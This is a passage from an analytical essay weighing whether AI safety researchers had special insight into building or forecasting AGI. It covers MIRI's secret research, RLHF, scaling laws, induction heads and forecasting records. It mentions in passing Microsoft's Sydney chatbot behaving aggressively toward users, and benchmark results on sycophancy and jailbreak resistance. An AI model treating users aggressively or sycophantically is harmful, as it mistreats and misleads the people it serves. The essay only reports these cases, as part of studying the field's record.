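If the theory was wrong, the insight behind it was a mistake, but if MIRI carried out the work badly, its files may still contain a good idea. Many at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the project while others left.

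Soares preferred to look for a faster approach, partly because he thought AGI might arrive before such slow work could produce anything useful. Giving up for this reason doesn't show that a team's ideas were wrong, but the team probably wasn't close to finishing.

MIRI was also trying to do something harder than build AGI, because it wanted an AGI that people could control. A group could fail at that and still know how to build one that nobody could control. So the failure is fairly direct evidence that MIRI didn't know how to build a safe AGI, but only indirect evidence about whether it knew how to build a dangerous one.

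MIRI deserves some credit for announcing the failure. An organisation that was only pretending to have secrets could have reported steady progress for years, since nobody outside could check. MIRI also had money at stake. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million that year. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors.

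MIRI did publish some research in 2020, but warned that its public work was not representative of the whole. Two of the results it found most interesting were Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", both mathematical frameworks for thinking about agents. In Garrabrant's framework, the boundary between an agent and the world around it depends on how you choose to divide up the situation, whereas older models treat that boundary as fixed. Kosoy's deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities you have considered. These results show that MIRI employed able theorists, but you could understand both completely and still not know how to build an AGI.

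MIRI had not changed its verdict by 2024. When it explained why it now put policy and communications first, it repeated Soares's words about the failure and said the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what alignment would probably require. By then, Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves smarter.

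Some of MIRI's staff had also been more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they expected, and now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. If they are right, there may be no secret idea behind AGI for anyone to hide.

### Taylor's account and Soares's reply

In 2019 Taylor published an essay that called short AI timelines a scam. She argued that various pressures push people to say AGI is near, and she criticized the habit of keeping the reasons secret. Some readers objected to the word "scam" because people can be biased without lying. Similarly, someone who claims to have a secret insight may be right, may be lying, or may sincerely believe in an idea that doesn't work.

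One reader defended secrecy with an imaginary researcher called Alice, who thinks a topic is too dangerous to share. Only someone who understands the topic could follow her reasons, so she can't explain her secrecy either, and outsiders have to decide whether to trust her.

Another reader suggested, as a compromise, that researchers in Alice's position publish their timelines as probabilities and say roughly how much of the forecast rests on private reasoning and how much on ordinary arguments such as base rates. This would reveal very little, and outsiders could at least see how much they were taking on trust.

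Another reader in the discussion brought up the Space Shuttle. In this telling, the United States claimed that the Shuttle would save money, although it obviously wouldn't. The Soviets assumed that it must have a secret use, so they built a copy to be ready. The reader's point was that a strategy can reveal technical facts. But there was no secret use, so the story is also a warning against assuming that clever people know something because they are acting strangely.

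Taylor's scepticism about AI itself has held up less well. One participant returned to the discussion six years later and admitted to badly underestimating AI's practical effects. That supports the people who expected fast progress, but it doesn't show that they had good secret reasons, since most of the progress came from published methods.

In a 2021 account of working at MIRI, Taylor recalled hearing there that the pieces of AGI already existed. Even if she remembered this exactly, it is not clear how much the speaker was claiming. Someone can believe that the pieces exist without knowing which ones are needed or how to combine them. A person could have come to a similar belief by looking at the state of machine learning, without any private insight.

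Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he thought he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. Besides the wording about nanotechnology, he mentioned the word "we", which he had used to mean humanity and suspected Taylor had taken to mean MIRI. Saying that humanity must do something drastic is only an opinion about what the world should do, but when a small organisation says it of itself, it sounds as though the organisation has a method and intends to use it.

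Soares also said that he makes concrete plans without expecting them to work. Taylor answered that the nanotechnology plan was an example and that she had not meant that MIRI in particular had to carry it out. She added a link to his reply in her own post. In his reply, Soares chose not to go through the old conversations one by one, and he neither confirmed nor denied the remark about the pieces of AGI, which was not among his examples.

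The same exchange included an argument about a tweet in which Yudkowsky wrote that if you knew how neural networks were solving your important problems, you would "never stop screaming". Taylor took this to mean that the truth about neural networks is very upsetting. Another commenter thought he was joking about how unreliable they are. A third pointed out that Chris Olah studies how neural networks solve problems, and that nobody had heard of him screaming. If a former colleague and other close readers can't agree on what such a remark means, outsiders shouldn't treat it as a hint of hidden knowledge.

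### "No one can check their work"

The best-known version of the complaint comes from the 2022 chat transcript. Taylor, who appears in it as Jess, said that Yudkowsky and Soares did not share their insights because of "danger", so "no one can check their work", and that from the outside it looked like "a lot of nothing".

The transcript is weak evidence about what happened inside MIRI. It is an edited excerpt from a private conversation, with some names removed, and one of the three speakers is anonymous. When Taylor posted it, she conceded that arguing convincingly for all its points would be difficult and take a long time.

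The anonymous speaker, X, went further than Taylor. X had once assumed that MIRI had private information about when AGI would come, but now thought that its leaders "were just feeding numbers to each other". Three friends might each guess a date, hear the other guesses, and move their own earlier out of respect for whoever is most worried. After a few rounds, they may all be confident that AGI is near without having learned anything new about AI.

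That can certainly happen, but X had no direct evidence that it happened at MIRI. X had also changed sides largely because of a conversation with the other two critics, so all three could be making the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore not much stronger evidence than a complaint from one of them.

Taylor also thought people claim unique skills for solving important problems to become important themselves, and then get stuck with promises that are hard to keep. Her example was Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company turned out not to have the technology it had advertised. The comparison seems too harsh for MIRI, which announced its own failure in 2020. Taylor herself said in the chat that MIRI no longer believed it had special access to solutions.

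She was right that outsiders could not check the private research. A commenter who defended the secrecy agreed that this is a problem, because people can lie about private insights without being held to account. But he thought it would be bad to spread ideas that could plausibly lead to a world-ending invention.

### What silence and failure are worth as evidence

The commenter's defence has some merit, since someone responsibly withholding a dangerous idea would leave critics with nothing to check. But someone with a bad idea, or none, would do the same, which is why MIRI's secrecy had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in the earlier example.

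The failure of the private programme is also weak evidence, but against a real insight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme like MIRI's would fail 70% of the time if its leaders had a real insight into AGI and 95% of the time if they had none. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.74. If you had put the chance of a real insight at 20%, the failure should lower it to about 16%. If you then count the secrecy as separate evidence, with its ratio of 1.2, the chance goes back up to about 18%, close to where you started.

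The 2001 forecast is probably stronger evidence, because it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Yudkowsky was in his early twenties then, and very confident in ideas about AGI that seem to have produced no progress. When someone has been sure of a key insight before and was apparently wrong, his confidence in another is less impressive, though this doesn't show that Yudkowsky's later ideas were bad.

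No public result shows that anyone at the Singularity Institute or MIRI has ever known how to build AGI. Nobody has publicly disproved it either, because that would require releasing the private theories and trying to build AGI with them, which the people who hold those theories would think reckless.

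## Has safety research in fact made AI more capable?

Nobody outside MIRI can test its private theories, but anyone can read a published method and check whether it improved AI systems. People who think safety researchers have contributed to capabilities can point to a few well-known cases. The important question in each case is whether the gain came from studying AI's dangers or from good machine learning work by able people who happened to worry about AI.

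### Training on human judgements

The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into assistants. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system with a numerical reward for what it does. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can try a simple formula for the reward, but the robot may then score highly without doing what anyone wanted. The paper connects this problem to worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, so its safety motive is explicit.

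In their method, people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of the system at work, and say which clip they prefer. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total reward, r₁ or r₂, and turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the predicted rewards for two clips are equal, the predicted probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is 50%. If clip 1 gets one point more, it is about 73%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the human choices. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy, the network that chooses the system's actions, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The policy's new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare.

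People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of human time, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the task's real reward.

Christiano and colleagues listed a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and acknowledged that two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, had used the same basic approach on much simpler tasks. Christiano's team made it work with modern neural networks. Still, Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He tried it anyway because he thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI depended on it. This is fairly good evidence that worrying about danger can lead someone to a useful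 method that others have neglected.

The method became commercially important when OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, its 2020 language model. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by OpenAI's alignment team to close this gap. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 further on those examples. The contractors also ranked different answers to the same prompt. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. They called the result InstructGPT.

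The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Between models of the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

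This was a large gain in usefulness, but it doesn't mean that the small model knew more than GPT-3, because the contractors were judging which answer they liked better, mostly on prompts that customers had sent. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores on some public tests fell, which they called an "alignment tax". They could greatly reduce the drop by mixing some of the original training back in.

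### How much RLHF sped up AI

Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, considered whether his work had done harm by speeding up AI. He thought the effect was small because RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other people would be increasingly certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. In a footnote he added later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He thought this work might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

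A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano disagreed. He said that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was easy for the public to use, and that many people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI could have had a very similar success by training the model on good example dialogues instead.

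The two came closer to agreeing once they had defined their terms. The critic was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside large companies, and guessed that it came to between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, an increase Christiano found plausible. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by a week or two, and put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing in part that much of the new money would go directly towards AGI.

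A better way to measure the effect of RLHF would be to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained with it. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 come fairly close. OpenAI further trained the older model on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and used reinforcement learning against a reward model for the newer one. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI may also have changed the data or other parts of the training. And because both models depended on human ratings, the comparison measures only the last step of RLHF, not what the ratings themselves contributed.

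The critic thought such comparisons leave out what matters to a company, which is how badly a chatbot behaves when people provoke it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, had behaved aggressively towards its users, and one commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, a company might need RLHF to make a chatbot it can sell. But another participant thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

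Even the critic's highest estimate is less than four months, and it covers the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Much of that effect comes from money and competition between companies, and would be the same if RLHF had taught nobody anything about intelligence.

Researchers have since found simpler alternatives to RLHF. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Another method needs no comparisons, only a label for whether each answer is desirable. RLHF started a productive line of research, but anyone who read the papers could contribute to it.

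### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a different kind of contribution in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that language models improve in a predictable way as they get bigger, train on more data and use more computing. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the relationship is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and N_c and α are constants fitted to experimental results. If α were 0.08, for example, making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by about 17%, and making it a hundred times larger would lower it by about 31%.

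The paper probably contributed to capabilities. The formula doesn't improve any model by itself, but a company that knows roughly what a bigger model will achieve can spend money on it with more confidence.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" is less closely connected with safety than RLHF is. Two of its authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had worked on the 2017 paper about human preferences, and Amodei had written about the dangers of badly specified objectives in 2016. Both later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, an AI company that strongly emphasizes safety, with Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others. Another author, Alec Radford, is best known for building OpenAI's early language models. The authors also thanked Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Chris Olah, who all work on safety, for discussions and comments. A person's career is only indirect evidence of why they worked on a particular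 paper, but several people involved were clearly thinking about safety.

It is much harder to see how studying danger helped them find the law. They trained many models of different sizes and plotted the results, which any well-funded laboratory could have done. Amodei had expected scaling to work, but that was a forecast. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) warns about "safety by association", the tendency to count research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even when the same work by other people would look like ordinary capabilities research. The scaling-laws paper seems best described as capabilities research by a group that included people with safety concerns.

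One participant in the RLHF discussion thought that safety-minded people had done more harm by helping to train language models, which sped up AI, than through their work on RLHF. If so, their contribution was real but is little evidence of special insight, because they were doing the same work as everyone else.

The later history of scaling laws also shows how far you can get without understanding why something works. By 2026, companies had been relying on scaling for years. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds to the formula a level of loss that no amount of scaling removes, and points out that the exponent is small in many experiments, so very large increases in computing can bring only modest improvements. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that small transformers followed power laws even when trained to predict random walks on a network that had no power laws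 in it. It also notes that one common formula for fitting the curves "lacks theoretical support".

### Induction heads and a new architecture

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, partly so that people can check whether it is safe. One of their best-known findings is the induction head, a part of a transformer that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harriet Vane" appeared on the first page and the latest word is "Harriet", an induction head makes "Vane" more likely to come next. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

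Researchers trying to build a rival to the transformer then used this finding. A transformer compares every word with every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. A state space model instead keeps a running summary and updates it with each new word. This needs less computation, but such models were worse at predicting language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used test tasks from the research on induction heads.

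In one task, a model reads 30 symbols. A special marker appears once in the middle and again at the end, and the model has to output the symbol that followed it the first time. Guessing gives 5% accuracy. A small transformer got 100%, while two existing state space models got 35.6% and 6.8%. In the other task, associative recall, a model has to remember several pairs of symbols and output the second symbol of a pair when it sees the first again. The state space models did better on this task, with 86% and 78%, but the transformer still beat them.

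Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models had trouble remembering what came after a particular event and comparing symbols far apart in a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component holds recent symbols, another stores information for the rest of the sequence, and the layer makes comparisons by multiplying signals. H3 solved the marker task perfectly and scored 99.8% on associative recall.

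They also measured the benefit on ordinary web text, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. The models all had about 125 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity without attention layers | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

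A transformer, which uses attention throughout, scored 20.6, so H3 alone closed most of the gap. H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, which beats the transformer. But one of the older designs reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers, although it had done very badly on the marker task. Nearly all of the improvement over the transformer therefore came from combining two kinds of layer, and the design inspired by induction heads added only 0.2.

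The approach also did well in larger models, up to 2.7 billion parameters, though these were still much smaller than GPT-3. Researchers have kept using similar tasks. For example, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which cites H3, is a benchmark for studying induction in transformers.

So interpretability did help people design a better architecture. But associative recall, the other test task, came from a 2016 machine-learning paper, not from safety research. Fu and colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford, also didn't need special access. They read about induction heads in published work, so any advantage the discovery gave in building AI was available to every reader.

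### What the safety benchmarks can show

These cases were all hand-picked. *Safetywashing* was more systematic, though it answers a somewhat different question. It took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. It then used a standard statistical method to find the single scale on which the models differed most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's position on it served as its capabilities score.

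They scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant "safer", then checked how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
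| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting attempts to get round its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's opinions | −66.8% |
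| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks tracked general ability closely, but the table doesn't prove that safety research makes AI more capable. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, a larger model may do better on both mathematics and TruthfulQA without any help from safety researchers. The negative figures mean that the more capable models in this group were more sycophantic, for instance, and knew more about weapons. They don't show that safety work makes models weaker.

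The researchers also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency, which covers the work on induction heads. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may be different for current ones. To measure a safety method's contribution, you would have to test the same model's abilities before and after applying the method. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT and found that their contractors clearly preferred its answers, but some of its test scores fell.

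### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano thought RLHF would definitely happen sooner or later, and a good deal of evidence supports him. Akrour's group had the basic idea by 2012. Two other projects, FLAN and T0, used ordinary language datasets to train models to follow instructions at about the same time as OpenAI's alignment team. They were less successful. The OpenAI team's model, InstructGPT, won 73% of comparisons against a baseline model, while the FLAN and T0 versions won 30% and 27% against the same baseline. But other people were already working on the problem and might soon have tried human ratings as well.

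The critic answered that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. That is a reasonable point against anyone who thinks RLHF would have appeared at exactly the same time, but Christiano didn't think that. Another reader argued that work others would have done anyway must have had no effect. The reply was that doing something sooner matters, and that in most of science this is the main kind of effect anything has.

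Scaling laws have a similar history. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits Hestness and colleagues with showing in 2017, three years before Kaplan's paper, that performance often depends predictably on model size, data and computing power.

Safety researchers still made these contributions, but this objection considerably weakens the claim that they had privileged insight. If outsiders already had half of the idea and would have had the rest in a year or two, the safety researchers' advantage was a head start and perhaps better motivation.

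The other difficulty is that people remember successes. Everyone in the field has heard of RLHF, but hardly anyone keeps a list of safety papers that had no effect on capabilities. Such a list would include logical induction, the result that MIRI staff checked so carefully before release. Debate and related methods also took much longer to become useful than their supporters had hoped. One participant in the RLHF discussion had expected them to start working at the size of one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and admitted being off by a factor of about a hundred.

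Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 out of 2,000 safety papers led to important gains in capabilities, and that 100 out of 50,000 ordinary machine-learning papers did. Both rates are 1 in 500, so working on safety would have given researchers no advantage, even though a list of the four safety papers might look very impressive. The true rates could favour either group. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so some contributions from safety research may go unnoticed.

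### The distance from here to AGI

RLHF is probably the most valuable thing safety research has given to capabilities, but it is useless without a capable model to apply it to. Even a perfect understanding of human feedback in 2017 would not have told you how to build a model that could write an essay. That took Google's transformer and generative pre-training, which means training a model to predict large amounts of text before giving it other tasks. Someone in the RLHF discussion pointed out that Radford introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment.

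A record of useful contributions is therefore weak evidence for the strongest claim. Suppose a group of able AI researchers who knew how to build AGI would have a 90% chance of producing at least one well-known improvement in ten years, and an equally able group without this knowledge would have an 80% chance. These numbers are also invented, but the second should be high because many research groups improve AI systems and almost none of them claim to know how to build AGI. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so if you had put the chance that the group knew how to build AGI at 1 in 1,000, such an improvement should raise it to about 1.1 in 1,000.

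## Do safety researchers predict AI progress better than others?

The claim about forecasting is the easiest of the three to check, but hardly any studies score safety researchers as a group. Most studies compare AI experts in general with "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and a safety researcher could belong to either group. The other evidence is about a few well-known individuals and consists mostly of predictions that their admirers or critics chose to bring up.

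### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's record has caused more argument than anyone else's in the field. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has long studied the subject. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as if misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, while Garfinkel put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe this century at a few per cent.

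Besides Flare and the 2001 forecast, Garfinkel cited an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty. In it, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive no later than 2010. He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. Garfinkel admits that citing something so old may be unfair, but he did so because the essay resembles Yudkowsky's later view of AI, which is also a confident and unusual prediction of doom from a new technology that Yudkowsky had already thought about a lot.

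Garfinkel admits that a complete review would surely look better than his list of unfavourable examples. He thought the list was fair because many people already respected Yudkowsky's judgement highly and Yudkowsky often pointed to his own successes. A list of misses can show that a record is mixed, but not how often someone is right. Some items on the list are also not failed forecasts. For instance, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, but whether that was a mistake depends on what you think of the arguments.

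### The 2008 debate

The most useful example for judging what Yudkowsky knew about AGI is his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom". Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team of programmers who added a few deep insights of their own to the published science. The AI would be clever enough to reprogram itself. The team would need little computing power, and AI would have had little effect on the world before then. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content" (roughly, data).

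They also discussed how big the jump would be. Hanson raised the figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, meaning the economy would grow by a factor of 1 followed by twenty zeros. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right except for the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that it would take some number of years to push an AI to a critical point, that the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and that it would improve further after that. Garfinkel thinks the prediction is still extreme if you halve the number of orders of magnitude and allow for a delay.

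Yudkowsky gave four reasons. The human genome fits into less than a gigabyte. The brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer's operating system. Chimpanzees have mostly the same brain architecture as people but do no science, so a small change in design can apparently make an enormous difference. Natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind.

Garfinkel has a good answer to the point about the genome. He finds it quite plausible that 10 million lines of code would be enough to set up a system that could learn to do whatever a given person can do. But a short program may need a huge amount of computing power to run, so hardware could still be the scarce resource.

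AI progress since 2008 has seemed to fit Hanson's side of the argument better, because the big advances used huge amounts of computing and data. But Hanson did not foresee deep learning either. He praised CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that he had done better than Hanson, and said that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had surprised people who shared Hanson's view that progress would be gradual.

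One critic replied that this was not a track record, because nobody had fixed the terms in advance, and demanded a numerical score. Another reader accused the critic of a double standard, since he had welcomed Garfinkel's equally informal list of Yudkowsky's misses. The accusation seems fair, because the same standard should apply to Yudkowsky's vague successes and failures.

### Original ideas and reliable probabilities

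Richard Ngo objected strongly to Garfinkel's post. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and thought most people with cleaner records had kept them by never making big claims. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He was more impressed that the effective altruism movement had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

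Garfinkel answered that whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He didn't dispute Yudkowsky's originality. But by 2022 the movement already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%, and an original thinker might be no better than others at judging that. The movement's shift is also only as sound as the reasons for it, and Garfinkel suspected that some of it came from deference.

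Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought this rarely matters much. If Yudkowsky says 90% and the right answer is 45%, he is wrong by a factor of two, which is small compared with everything else a funder of alignment research is unsure about.

Another commenter gave a counterexample. Work to prevent human extinction from a pandemic only matters if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 50%, that work keeps half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, the commenter's guess at Yudkowsky's view, the work keeps one ten-thousandth. That 5,000-fold difference in value is easily enough to change where the money should go.

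Ngo replied that you shouldn't take one number from Yudkowsky and combine it with your own views on everything else. You should take his whole view of the world, correct it for overconfidence, and give it some weight. Say you are deciding whether to fund a project that is only worthwhile if a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. He thinks that is 90% likely and everyone else thinks it is 10% likely. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, gives it a weight of 30%, and gives everyone else the other 70%:

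0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

So giving Yudkowsky a lot of extra weight only doubles the value of the project. Both calculations are correct. Differences in probability matter far more near certainty than in the middle, so Yudkowsky's record should worry you more if you plan to use his most extreme numbers. Even if Ngo is right about deference, he is praising the ability to notice important questions early, which someone can have without knowing how to build AGI.

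### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly difficult to find something they could bet on. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary progress until a sudden and fatal change, and Christiano expected smooth growth throughout, so both tended to forecast the next few years by extending current trends. Christiano pointed out that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later claim those years as a success for his view.

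They did find one disagreement, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%.

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Christiano accepted the result.

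One way to score the two men is to measure how surprised each should have been, in bits:

surprise = log₂(1 / probability given to what happened)

If you gave something a 50% chance and it happened, your surprise is 1 bit, the same as when a coin lands heads. At 25%, it is 2 bits, the same as two heads in a row. Lower surprise is better.

Other people had forecast the same event. A reader of Christiano's post set up a market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, and another reader reported betting the probability down from 58% to 40%. A third reader put the chance at 30%. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also made predictions, which the organisers scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

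| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| Manifold market, soon after it opened | 40% to 58% | 1.3 to 0.8 bits |

These people answered at different times and the exact conditions varied, so small differences mean nothing. Even so, Yudkowsky clearly did better than Christiano and much better than the superforecasters, but worse than anonymous people betting play money. One commenter guessed at the time that most people who work in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. If they were generally more accurate than Yudkowsky, his forecast is not evidence that he knew something outsiders didn't.

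Yudkowsky scored exactly 1 bit better than Christiano, so if you had trusted them equally, you would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because the two gave that outcome similar probabilities, 92% and 84%. Christiano at first suggested that readers might double Yudkowsky's weight. After someone objected that each of them had only thought about the question for a few hours, Christiano agreed that doubling would be too much.

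Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, there might have been no gold in 2025. Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither company's model solved it.

He had also said beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. So the result should have changed his view of AI much more than it should change an outsider's view of the two forecasters.

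### Amodei and Kokotajlo

In another conversation from late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view of AI. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. Amodei had expected language models to keep improving as they got bigger, when many people thought they would level off. Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any, and said he does not expect to know such things except in "a rare flash of predictability".

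Amodei's forecast was probably the most valuable one about AI by anyone with a safety background. But he was a research leader at OpenAI, where he could train larger models and watch the results, and he later co-wrote the scaling-laws paper. Colleagues with no interest in safety could see the same results. Ngo recalled that Christiano, also at OpenAI, was optimistic about language models in summer 2018, but did not know how far the company's internal work on GPT-2 had got by then. Outsiders can't easily tell whether forecasts like these came from good judgment or from seeing the data early.

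Daniel Kokotajlo had no such advantage when he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the next five years of AI, in August 2021. He imagined widespread chatbots, models trained on pictures as well as text, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the arrival of capable AI assistants in 2026. Much of this came true, and he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT. Some advances came sooner than he predicted. In his story, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta had a strong Diplomacy program by late 2022.

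In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. They later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that AI had moved at about 65% of the pace they had described. If that ratio held, events that the scenario fits into two years would take about three. Kokotajlo's forecasts were therefore somewhat too slow in 2021 and too fast in 2025, but both were much closer than most people's. Scenarios like these are hard to score, however, because they don't attach probabilities to events.

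### Experts and superforecasters

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who were both close to the safety field, made one of the first systematic comparisons of AI forecasters. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from the laypeople's, or from past predictions that had already failed. In both groups the most common forecast was 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to be exciting but far enough that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

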